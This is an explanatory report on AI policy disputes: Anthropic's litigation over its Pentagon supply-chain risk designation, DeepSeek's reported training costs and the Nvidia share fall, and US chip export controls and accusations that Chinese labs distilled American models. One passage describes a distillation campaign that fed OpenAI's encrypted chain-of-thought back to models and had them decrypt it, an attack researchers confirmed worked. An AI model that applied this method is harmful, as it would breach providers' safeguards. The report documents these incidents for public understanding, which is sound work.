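Michael had claimed in his risk assessment that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The evidence in California contradicted this, and the government did not rebut it. Once Anthropic delivers a model, it cannot access, alter or shut down that model. It can make changes only by training a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) confirms that the government abandoned the claim.

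Michael had also written that Anthropic demanded an "approval role" in operations. He later traced this claim to a December 2025 meeting where Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon could call them to request an exception to one of the two limits. The offer would have loosened a prohibition, although an officer with little time might well see having to call as a veto. In another incident, an unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

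On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law at issue defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and the judge found that Anthropic did not fit that definition. She also found that the government had retaliated against protected speech. Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors went beyond what the law allowed. Amodei (2026) had pointed out in March, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, that the Pentagon's own letter was narrower than the ban.

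The D.C. Circuit took the opposite view of the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. That law covers "any person", not just an adversary, who might "otherwise manipulate" a product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks can count as manipulation even if the company means well. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but thought that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" future restrictions on work it considered authorised. The court upheld the designation because of what Anthropic might do, without requiring proof that it would impose such restrictions. The government had by then given up its claim about what Anthropic could do to a model already in use.

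OpenAI appears to have more technical control over how the Pentagon uses its model than Anthropic did. OpenAI runs its safety stack while the Pentagon uses the model, and OpenAI can change the classifiers at any time. The Pentagon accepted that arrangement, so a supplier's technical control cannot by itself explain why it rejected Anthropic. The Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI more, or cared mainly about the words "all lawful purposes".

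For now the Pentagon may keep removing Claude and may forbid its contractors to use it in Pentagon work, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

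## DeepSeek's reported training cost and the fall in chip shares

In December 2024 DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released its V3 model and reported that training it had cost $5.576 million. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost about $589 billion in market value, and news reports attributed the fall to DeepSeek. The $5.576 million figure was probably accurate for one training run, but by then news sites were giving it as the cost of developing a different model.

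### What the $5.576 million covers

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek counted the GPU hours it had used. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that does most of the work in AI, and a GPU hour is one chip running for one hour.) It then assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 GPU hours × $2 = $5,576,000.

| Stage | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
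| Pre-training: learning to predict text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Context extension: learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training: learning to follow instructions and reason | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The reported GPU hours are consistent with the rest of DeepSeek's description. The company says it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and needed 180,000 GPU hours for each trillion, which comes to 2,664,000 GPU hours. Its 2,048 chips would take about 54 days to do that, running continuously.

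The dollar figure is less informative than the number of GPU hours, because DeepSeek assumed a price of $2 an hour and didn't say it had paid that. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to predict about 2.5 million GPU hours for a model like V3, close to DeepSeek's count, but estimates a cost of only $2.9 million because it assumes a lower hourly price.

DeepSeek wrote directly below its total that it had left out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one part of a design to find out how much it contributes. The calculation also has no entry for salaries, data collection or running the model after release. DeepSeek used an early R1-series model to teach V3 to reason, and the table has no separate entry for making that model.

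### How far outsiders could check it

DeepSeek published V3's files, so anyone could see how large the model was and estimate the work needed to train it. V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. Epoch AI, a research organisation, therefore calculated

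6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Based on the hours DeepSeek reported, its chips ran at about 23 per cent of their maximum speed, which Epoch AI called unspectacular. Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek was underreporting and thought the cost was, if anything, high for such a model.

Other developers have since reported training runs of a similar size. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). *Olmo 3* (2025) calculates that training Olmo 3, a smaller open model, would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. The model's developers prefer to report how long the work took, because a single dollar figure leaves out much of that work.

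These comparisons make DeepSeek's number plausible without proving it. The model's size is public, but the 14.8 trillion training tokens are DeepSeek's own count. Secretly training on twice as many would have doubled the computation, and outsiders could not have seen that from the model files.

### From one training run to the price of a model

The cost was public from V3's release, when the programmer Simon Willison called it by far the most interesting detail. He wrote that it was now possible to train a frontier-class model for less than $6 million, and pointed out that Meta had used 11 times as many GPU hours for Llama 3.1 405B. A week or so later, Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* warned readers not to treat the cost of the last training run as the cost of a frontier model. Its author, who helps build open models at the research institute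 Ai2, wrote that his team had trained about 1,000 versions of one model to find a good method, and that only one of them would appear in a calculation like DeepSeek's.

On 20 January, DeepSeek released R1, which it had built by training V3 further in chain-of-thought reasoning. The paper that came with R1 gave no cost, so reporters used V3's. On the day shares fell, McKenna (2025) wrote in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* that the company claimed to have made R1 "in two months for under $6 million". V3's pre-training had taken roughly two months. Two days later, Gülen (2025) wrote in *Is Nvidia still unstoppable* that developing the model had reportedly required $6 million. By then, reporters were presenting V3's training cost as the cost of developing R1 and omitting the exclusions.

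Comparisons with American companies made the gap look larger. Lyons (2025), in *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3*, recalls that Altman had said training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, and that Amodei had spoken of $100 million for current models and $1 billion for some in training. Neither listed the costs he was counting. If their figures included experiments or staff, different accounting explains part of the gap with DeepSeek's figure.

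The numbers continued to change in later retellings. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) describes an AI fact-checker that correctly flagged a statement about V3's cost for giving 2,788 million GPU hours instead of 2.788 million. But the fact-checker also labeled the $5.6 million figure an outside estimate that was not in the V3 paper, although the paper states it on its fifth page.

### The fall of 27 January

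Nvidia's shares closed 16.86 per cent lower that Monday, the largest one-day loss of market value by any company, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). The price fell from $142.62 to $118.51. *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History* (Athrappully, 2025) puts the loss at $593.7 billion rather than $589 billion, probably because it uses a slightly different share count.

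The Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, fell 3.1 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. Broadcom, which also makes AI chips, fell 17 per cent, according to Gizchina's *NVIDIA Loses $600 Billion as US Reacts to DeepSeek’s Rise*. Dell, Oracle and Super Micro, which build or equip data centres, each fell at least 8.7 per cent, NBC DFW reports. These larger falls suggest that investors were worried about spending on AI computing in particular. Nvidia's shares were also already expensive, having risen 239 per cent in 2023 and 171 per cent in 2024.

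### The 50,000 chips

DeepSeek said it had 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, bought before the United States restricted their export, and that it had trained V3 on H800s (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia designed the H800 for China to comply with US export rules at the time. It has the same computing power as the H100, then one of Nvidia's best chips, but slower connections between chips. Chinese companies could buy it legally until October 2023, and Sherwood News thinks DeepSeek did so. DeepSeek had reasons to understate its resources. Achieving more with less is flattering, and admitting to having any banned chips could cause it trouble.

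Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, gave a much higher number. "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s," he told CNBC, adding that the company could not talk about them because of export controls. He gave no evidence or source, and nobody could check the figure. Scale AI sold training data to OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to Newsio (2025), so its customers were DeepSeek's competitors, and Wang had described AI as a race that America must win. In the same week he said that Scale AI's tests showed R1 to be roughly level with the best American models, a claim that went against his customers' interests and that others could check by running R1 themselves.

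Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, replied "Obviously" to a clip of Wang's remarks but added no information. The Express Tribune then wrote that Wang had "confirmed" DeepSeek's use of banned H100s.

The figure of 50,000 predated Wang's interview, and sources applied it to different types of chip. Earlier in January, Interconnects had cited estimates of between 20,000 and 50,000 "A100 equivalent" chips, and attributed the higher one to Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis. After the fall in chip shares, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the weaker H20. They warned that this was not the same as 50,000 H100s. They estimated that about 10,000 were H100s and another 10,000 were H800s, and that DeepSeek had many more H20s on order. DeepSeek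 shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it. Wang may have heard a version of Patel's estimate and changed the type of chip, but he never said so.

Patel and colleagues follow chip production closely, and they mention that DeepSeek boasted in job advertisements of access to tens of thousands of GPUs. But most of their evidence is in a model they sell to subscribers, so other readers have to trust them. They also have a commercial interest in being seen as well informed.

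Nvidia, which wanted to keep selling to China, said that DeepSeek's work fully complied with export rules, according to Saleem, in *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek’s Breakthrough Is “Fully” Compliant With US Export Restrictions*. Amodei, who was competing with DeepSeek and campaigning for stricter controls, repeated the figure of 50,000 Hopper chips in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* but cautioned that "we can't be certain it is true". He also thought it very likely that some of DeepSeek's chips had been smuggled, Data Center Dynamics reports. In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies to get around the controls, according to Taipei Times (2025). None of them published records that would let outsiders count the chips.

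Wang's claim and the $5.576 million figure could both be true, though many commentators treated the claim as a reason to disbelieve the figure. DeepSeek said that it had trained V3 on 2,048 chips, but it did not say that these were all the chips it owned. If it had 50,000 and ran them all year, they would supply 438 million GPU hours, and V3's final training would use 0.6 per cent of them. At $2 per GPU hour, the full year's computing would be worth $876 million.

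### What the larger estimates count

Estimates of DeepSeek's spending ranged from a few million dollars to more than a billion, largely because the people making them were measuring different things.

| Estimate | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | $5.6 million | Chip time for V3's final training |
| Epoch AI | About $6 million | Chip time for V3's pre-training and R1's additional training |
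| Interconnects | $11–22 million | Chip time for V3's experiments, if they took two to four times the reported hours (priced here at $2 an hour) |
| Interconnects | About $500 million | One year of running the company |
| Amodei | About $1 billion | Buying 50,000 Hopper chips, if DeepSeek has them |
| Patel and colleagues | $1.6 billion | Buying servers |
| Patel and colleagues | $944 million | Operating them |

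Neither the sum of these figures nor the highest of them is the cost of V3, because servers last for years and are used for several models, and High-Flyer used some of DeepSeek's for trading. The lower figures cover training V3 once, for someone who already knew the method, while the higher ones cover what it takes to have a company that can invent it. Gavin Baker, an investor whom McKenna quotes, made this distinction on the day chip shares fell, writing that a $6 million run could produce a model as good as R1 if the laboratory had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research and had much larger clusters of chips.

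The estimates for the whole company are also the least certain. *Interconnects* acknowledges not knowing what it costs to do business in China, or whether DeepSeek owned or rented its chips. Patel and colleagues' total depends on their count of chips. But even DeepSeek's own 10,000 A100s rule out the idea that the company ran on $6 million. In a 2024 interview quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), its chief executive said, "Money has never been the problem for us," and explained that the problem was the ban on advanced chips.

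### What came out in September 2025

DeepSeek first published a cost for R1 eight months after the fall in chip shares, when *Nature* printed a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) gives the cost in a supplement, and the revised preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), includes the calculation. R1-Zero, a first version of the model, took 101,000 GPU hours, the final R1 took 41,000, and preparing training examples took 5,000. At $2 an hour, these 147,000 hours come to $294,000.

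The sum covers only the additional training that turned V3 into R1. Adding V3's pre-training and context extension brings the total to 2,930,000 hours, or $5.86 million. The reporters who wrote in January that R1 had cost "under $6 million" had used a figure for another model, but they were right by DeepSeek's narrow way of counting.

The new number is less than a third of Epoch AI's January estimate of about $1 million for the extra training, which Epoch had thought equally likely to be too high or too low. Patel and colleagues had argued the same month that DeepSeek left the amount of computing out of the first R1 paper because it would have revealed more chips than the company admitted to. The supplement describes a run on 512 H800s, a quarter of the number used for V3. If that is accurate, disclosing the computing used for the final training would have revealed little. The supplement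 also mentions preparatory experiments with a smaller model on A100s, but doesn't give their hours.

Peer review made the claim somewhat more credible. Reviewers pressed DeepSeek for technical details, and one of them, Subbarao Kambhampati, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that the company "basically showed its hand". Another, Lewis Tunstall, said that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method suggested that it works without copying OpenAI's models, which American companies had accused DeepSeek of doing. But reviewers do not inspect a company's computing records, so the figure of 147,000 hours still rests on DeepSeek's own account.

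Some news outlets then repeated January's mistake with a smaller number. One website ran Reuters' story under the headline *DeepSeek's Hit AI Model Cost Much Less to Train than Reported* (2025), which implied that $294,000 replaced the earlier figure. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared the $294,000 with Amodei's forecast that a future model might cost $100 billion. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained in its text that the $294,000 was in addition to about $6 million for the base model, but the line under its headline gave $300,000 as the cost of making R1.

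### Did investors misread the figure?

One reason to think investors misread the claim is that the popular version would have been much worse news for Nvidia than the accurate one. If a company could develop a leading model from nothing for $6 million, its rivals would have little reason to buy chips by the tens of thousands. They would still need those chips if developing the model first took hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing for experiments. In testimony to Congress, Gregory Allen criticised commentators who thought DeepSeek had proved that advanced AI does not need huge numbers of advanced chips. McKenna's article shows that the false version was in circulation on the day of the fall.

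The timing fits this explanation poorly. DeepSeek had published the figure and its exclusions a month earlier. Investors on holiday may have missed it, but the new events of late January were R1's release, its good results and the sudden attention to both. Journalists' errors are also weak evidence of what fund managers believed. Baker, a hedge fund manager, understood the exclusions and pointed them out publicly while shares were falling.

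Investors also had real news to react to. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with inferior chips, had nearly matched OpenAI's o1 with its R1 model. In DeepSeek's reported results, o1 beat R1 on only 6 of the 11 tests that had scores for both. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Epoch AI attributed most of that difference to OpenAI's profit margin. A price war over models would hurt OpenAI more than Nvidia, but it could eventually leave Nvidia's customers with less money for chips.

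The gain in efficiency was real too, though less sudden than it looked. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls to a quarter every year. At that rate, matching the result of a $100 million training run would cost about $6 million two years later. Amodei likewise called V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve", and though he had an interest in playing down a competitor, his description fits those estimates. Epoch AI thought DeepSeek was still about six months behind the leading American laboratories in efficiency. An investor who had followed the trend would have learned from V3 mainly that a Chinese company was keeping up with it.

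Even a large gain in efficiency need not reduce demand for chips. If each task takes a tenth of the computing, total demand still rises as long as people want more than ten times as many tasks done. Analysts at the investment firm Cantor predicted more demand for computing and recommended buying Nvidia's shares. Patel and colleagues reported within days that rental prices for Nvidia's H100 chips were rising.

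Spending since then has supported the optimists' view. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, including data centres, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to a 2026 Tom's Hardware report, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. This does not show that selling in January 2025 was foolish. If investors who had never considered that cheap AI might halve Nvidia's value came to see a one-in-three chance of it, a 17 per cent fall in the share price would be the correct response. There would still be a two-in-three chance that the boom continued.

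R1 and the attention it received explain the timing of the fall better than the cost figure does. The misreading of that figure may have made the fall larger, but nobody can say by how much, because investors heard the false version of the claim and the real news about R1 in the same week.

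## Claims about Chinese developers in US export and trade decisions

DeepSeek's R1 surprised officials in Washington as well as investors. Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's ties with the military and intelligence agencies, said DeepSeek had stunned government and industry, according to The Washington Times (2025). The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and R1 started an argument about whether the restrictions were working. Since then the government has blocked and later allowed exports of Nvidia's H20 chip, allowed exports of the much faster H200, and tightened other rules. Supporters and opponents of these decisions made claims about how far Chinese models lag, how many chips Huawei can make, and how much Chinese developers copy American models.

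### How far Chinese models lag

In June 2025 Trump's adviser David Sacks put Chinese models three to six months behind American ones. That November Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said China was "nanoseconds behind". A year later Amodei estimated the gap at 6 to 12 months. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that Chinese developers distil American models (train their own models on the outputs) and "can never get ahead of us", according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The same week Nick Andersen, acting head of the cybersecurity agency CISA, warned that distillation threatened to close the gap, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Both could be right, since a developer that copies can catch up without taking the lead,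 but Bessent made the problem sound much less urgent.

Researchers' measurements of the lag also differed. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro were about as good as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 it had estimated a lag of six to ten months, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested three DeepSeek models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model did better on almost all of them, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity.

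How many months a difference in scores represents depends on how fast the best American score is rising. If a Chinese model is 10 points behind on some index, it is eight months behind when the best American score rises by 15 points a year, but four months behind when that score rises by 30 points a year. Faster American progress can therefore shorten the lag in months while the difference in ability stays the same.

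The lag also depends on when someone measures it. If a Chinese developer releases a model in July that matches an American one from January, the lag is six months. If no better Chinese model appears by November, the lag has grown to ten months, even if Chinese research has gone as fast as before. A politician can therefore make the lag look smaller by quoting it just after a Chinese release, or larger by waiting until just before the next one.

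The estimated gap also depends on which models are compared. The British institute looked at open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, so it may have missed better Chinese models that their developers keep closed. American companies also have unreleased models, which would make the gap between laboratories wider than the gap between products.

Benchmark scores may overstate the capabilities of Chinese models. In April 2026 the State Department told its diplomats that distilled models seem to match the originals on selected benchmarks but lack their full performance, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. If so, a ranking like the one in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which places GLM-5.2 alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5, would overestimate the Chinese model. CyberScoop reports that Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes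 the Kimi models, conceded that its K3 model still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. A developer has little reason to invent a weakness, so this concession is more informative than the company's claim to have beaten everyone else.

### How many chips Huawei can make

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. He also warned against a false sense of security, because China was investing heavily and catching up. By December, according to Bloomberg, US officials had concluded that Huawei could make a few million Ascend 910C chips in 2026.

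Outside estimates were mostly nearer to Kessler's. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, estimated that Huawei's output in total computing power was about 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2 per cent by 2027, because Nvidia was growing faster.

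Estimates disagree partly because some count dies and others count finished chips. Each 910C contains two processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating), so a count of dies is twice as high as a count of chips. Gregory Allen, whose testimony on DeepSeek came up earlier, reported that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through intermediaries. Those dies would be enough for up to a million chips, but because TSMC made them, they are little evidence of what Chinese factories can produce. Huawei may also lack the fast memory it needs to finish chips for which it has the dies.

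Opinions on quality vary for a similar reason. By SemiAnalysis's figures, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system has about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's comparable NVL72. However, it uses 384 chips instead of 72 and about four times as much electricity, so each Huawei chip has less than a third of the computing power of one of Nvidia's. An official will therefore conclude that Huawei has caught up when comparing systems but is far behind when comparing chips. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes Huawei's 910C chip as slower than Nvidia's chips but increasingly good enough for commercial use.

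The companies' own statements are hard to interpret. Huang called Huawei one of the world's most formidable technology companies, but Nvidia's argument that American restrictions only help Chinese rivals depended on there being a strong one. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in June 2025 that Americans exaggerated his company's achievements and that its chips were a generation behind. This may also have served Huawei's interests, because Washington has less reason to let Nvidia compete for Huawei's customers in China if it thinks Huawei is weak.

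### Whether Chinese developers copied American models

Developers commonly use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* says that the company does not sell access to Claude in China and that Chinese laboratories get around this through resellers with large networks of fraudulent accounts.

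#### What Anthropic and OpenAI published

| Accusation | Accused | Accounts | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | about 24,000 | more than 16 million |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Alibaba | about 25,000 | 28.8 million |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Moonshot | 5,380 | almost 300,000 |
| OpenAI, 30 September 2026 | A group with people linked to Moonshot at its core | more than 4,000 | 16,000 |

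According to Just Security, MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges in the February accusation and Moonshot for more than 3.4 million, which leaves only a small share for DeepSeek, the most famous of the three. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that the alleged Alibaba campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June. Each account made about 26 requests a day on average over those 45 days, which a busy programmer could easily do. A company looking for distillation therefore has to find signs of coordination between accounts, such as round-the-clock traffic or many new subscriptions that immediately reach their limits.

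OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to obtain its models' hidden chain-of-thought reasoning. OpenAI encrypts this reasoning and sends it to the customer's computer, which returns it with the next request so OpenAI does not have to store it. The operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked a model to decrypt it. Activity began on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI logged the 16,000 requests. It later found a related group of more than 15,000 users, according to Infobae (2026), and had stopped the campaign by 28 July.

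OpenAI said that the attempts were not necessarily successful and that it didn't know whether all the operators belonged to one group. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* points out that OpenAI did not give a success rate, name the models involved, or say how many of the users had links to Moonshot.

The number of requests does not show how much an accused company gained. At 1,000 tokens each, the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first accusation would total 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the text DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. But teaching a trained model a particular skill takes far less data. DeepSeek reported in its R1 paper that about 800,000 examples gave smaller models much of R1's reasoning ability. Sixteen million exchanges could therefore be very valuable, depending on how many produced good examples.

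#### What outsiders could check

Independent researchers confirmed that the method OpenAI described could work. In early July they fed encrypted reasoning from the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to weaker models from the same companies, which wrote it out in plain text. The attacks stopped working after the companies acknowledged the report. The researchers' results do not show who else had used the method. A congressional committee also found public software for relaying requests to American models, including two code repositories that people had copied and modified about 11,000 times, according to ASIS International.

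The most specific accusation came on 22 July, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He published no evidence, and *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that AI researchers soon objected to this. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research, found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* ("White House accuses Chinese creators of the most powerful open AI model, Kimi K3"). His finding makes it more likely that K3 learned from text written by some version of Claude, but that text could have come from an older version or from conversations posted online.

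Sceptics also doubted that Moonshot had enough time to distil Fable. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) ("Did China's Kimi K3 distil Fable?") counts only 15 days between Fable's release on 1 July and the preview of K3. That count leaves out a short period in June when customers had Fable, before the Commerce Department restricted it and Anthropic shut off access. A laboratory that already has accounts can also move quickly. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The timing makes large-scale use of Fable less likely but does not rule it out. OpenAI's disclosure does not settle the question, because it does not concern Anthropic's models and the largest bursts came a week after the preview of K3.

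In September the government published its fullest account, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It names six companies and describes distillation as the "critical core" of their development. The agencies may have good evidence that they have to keep secret, but some of the details they published are inconsistent. They write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September. By then V3 and R1 had been public for months. DeepSeek could have used these newer models for its updated versions of V3 and R1, but not during the period the agencies give.

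The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away under a licence allowing almost any use, so its inclusion adds little to an accusation of theft. These problems are a reason for someone outside the agencies to examine the rest of the evidence, but they do not clear either company.

#### The replies

In July, Moonshot denied creating K3 by distillation. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, though OpenAI had much to gain from an accusation. DeepSeek told the scientists who reviewed its R1 paper for *Nature* that it had not trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 might include text written by other companies' models. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press about the agencies' advisory.

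China's Commerce Ministry called the advisory baseless and said distillation is a common, neutral technique. It also accused Washington of a double standard, saying that American developers had disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). Chinese companies publish many models for others to use, so distilling those differs from using false accounts to reach a service closed to China. The ministry's answer is a stronger reply to the claim that distillation is theft in itself than to the claim that these companies broke the rules.

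### Selling the H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the export limits of October 2023. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to sell it to China, citing a risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. In July it agreed to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from these sales, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

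Kessler's estimate that Huawei could make 200,000 chips came between the decision to block the H20 and the decision to allow it, and it supports the first better than the second. If Huawei could make so few, Chinese developers had little to replace the H20 with, and blocking it would have slowed them. Lutnick's argument is stronger if Huawei can make many chips and Nvidia is about to lose the market. But the estimate may not have mattered much. Bessent called the H20 a negotiating chip in the trade talks with China, in which the United States wanted access to rare-earth minerals.

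In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has nearly seven times the computing power of the H20, to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 per cent. He said this would protect national security, create jobs and keep America's lead in AI, according to Evertiq's *Trump approves limited Nvidia H200 AI chip exports to China* (2025). Officials reportedly thought that H200 sales could slow China's move to its own chips while Nvidia's newer generations remained barred. Kessler, who had given Congress the low estimate, now said that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Nvidia had lobbied for the change for months and stood to gain the most from it, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

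The estimate of Huawei's output makes a large difference to this decision. On paper, an Ascend 910C does about four-fifths as many operations per second as an H200, so 600,000 H200s are worth about 760,000 of Huawei's chips. If Huawei makes 200,000 a year, those H200s would add almost four times its annual output to China's supply. If it makes 3 million, they would add about a quarter. The sale looks like a modest concession that takes customers from Huawei under the higher estimate, but under the lower one it seems to give China computing power it could not have produced.

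The formal rule followed in January 2026. It limited Nvidia's chip shipments to China to half the number it sold to American customers for use in the United States, and it required third-party US laboratories to test the chips before they were shipped.

Then Beijing restricted imports of the H200 to encourage its companies to buy Chinese processors. By November about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong, although several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of licensed Hopper chips, which include the H200, for the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them. The plan to keep China dependent had rested on the assumption that the Chinese government would allow it. The restrictions do not show which estimate of Huawei's output was right, because a government might accept a shortage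 for a few years to build up its own industry.

Nvidia gave no reason for stopping. Huang had resigned a week earlier over reports of a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer. American authorities suspect the former executive of spying for China, an accusation Beijing denies. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, and its board said his return posed no national security risk, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*.

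### Blacklists and rented chips

American companies need a licence to supply anyone on the Commerce Department's Entity List and will probably not get one. In March 2025 the department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which a review committee judged to have developed large models for military purposes. The academy replied that the decision had no factual basis, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*.

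A committee of several agencies approved adding DeepSeek to the US blacklist in 2025, and a State Department official said publicly that the company had supported China's military and intelligence services. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026) reports that more than a year later the government had still not listed DeepSeek or more than 100 other companies. According to the report's unnamed sources, officials wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Officials did not say that the evidence had weakened. A stronger accusation might have made no difference, since the committee was already convinced.

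Bessent said in July 2026 that he was considering blacklisting Moonshot over the Fable claim. American AI companies stood to gain from that, because Moonshot's K3 costs several times less to use than their own models. But the department added nobody to the list until 23 November, when it added seven companies, including Megaspeed and Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, but not Moonshot. The department cited a significant risk that the seven were diverting chips or could do so in future, but described no specific violation by Apex. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips and promises to use every legal avenue, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*.

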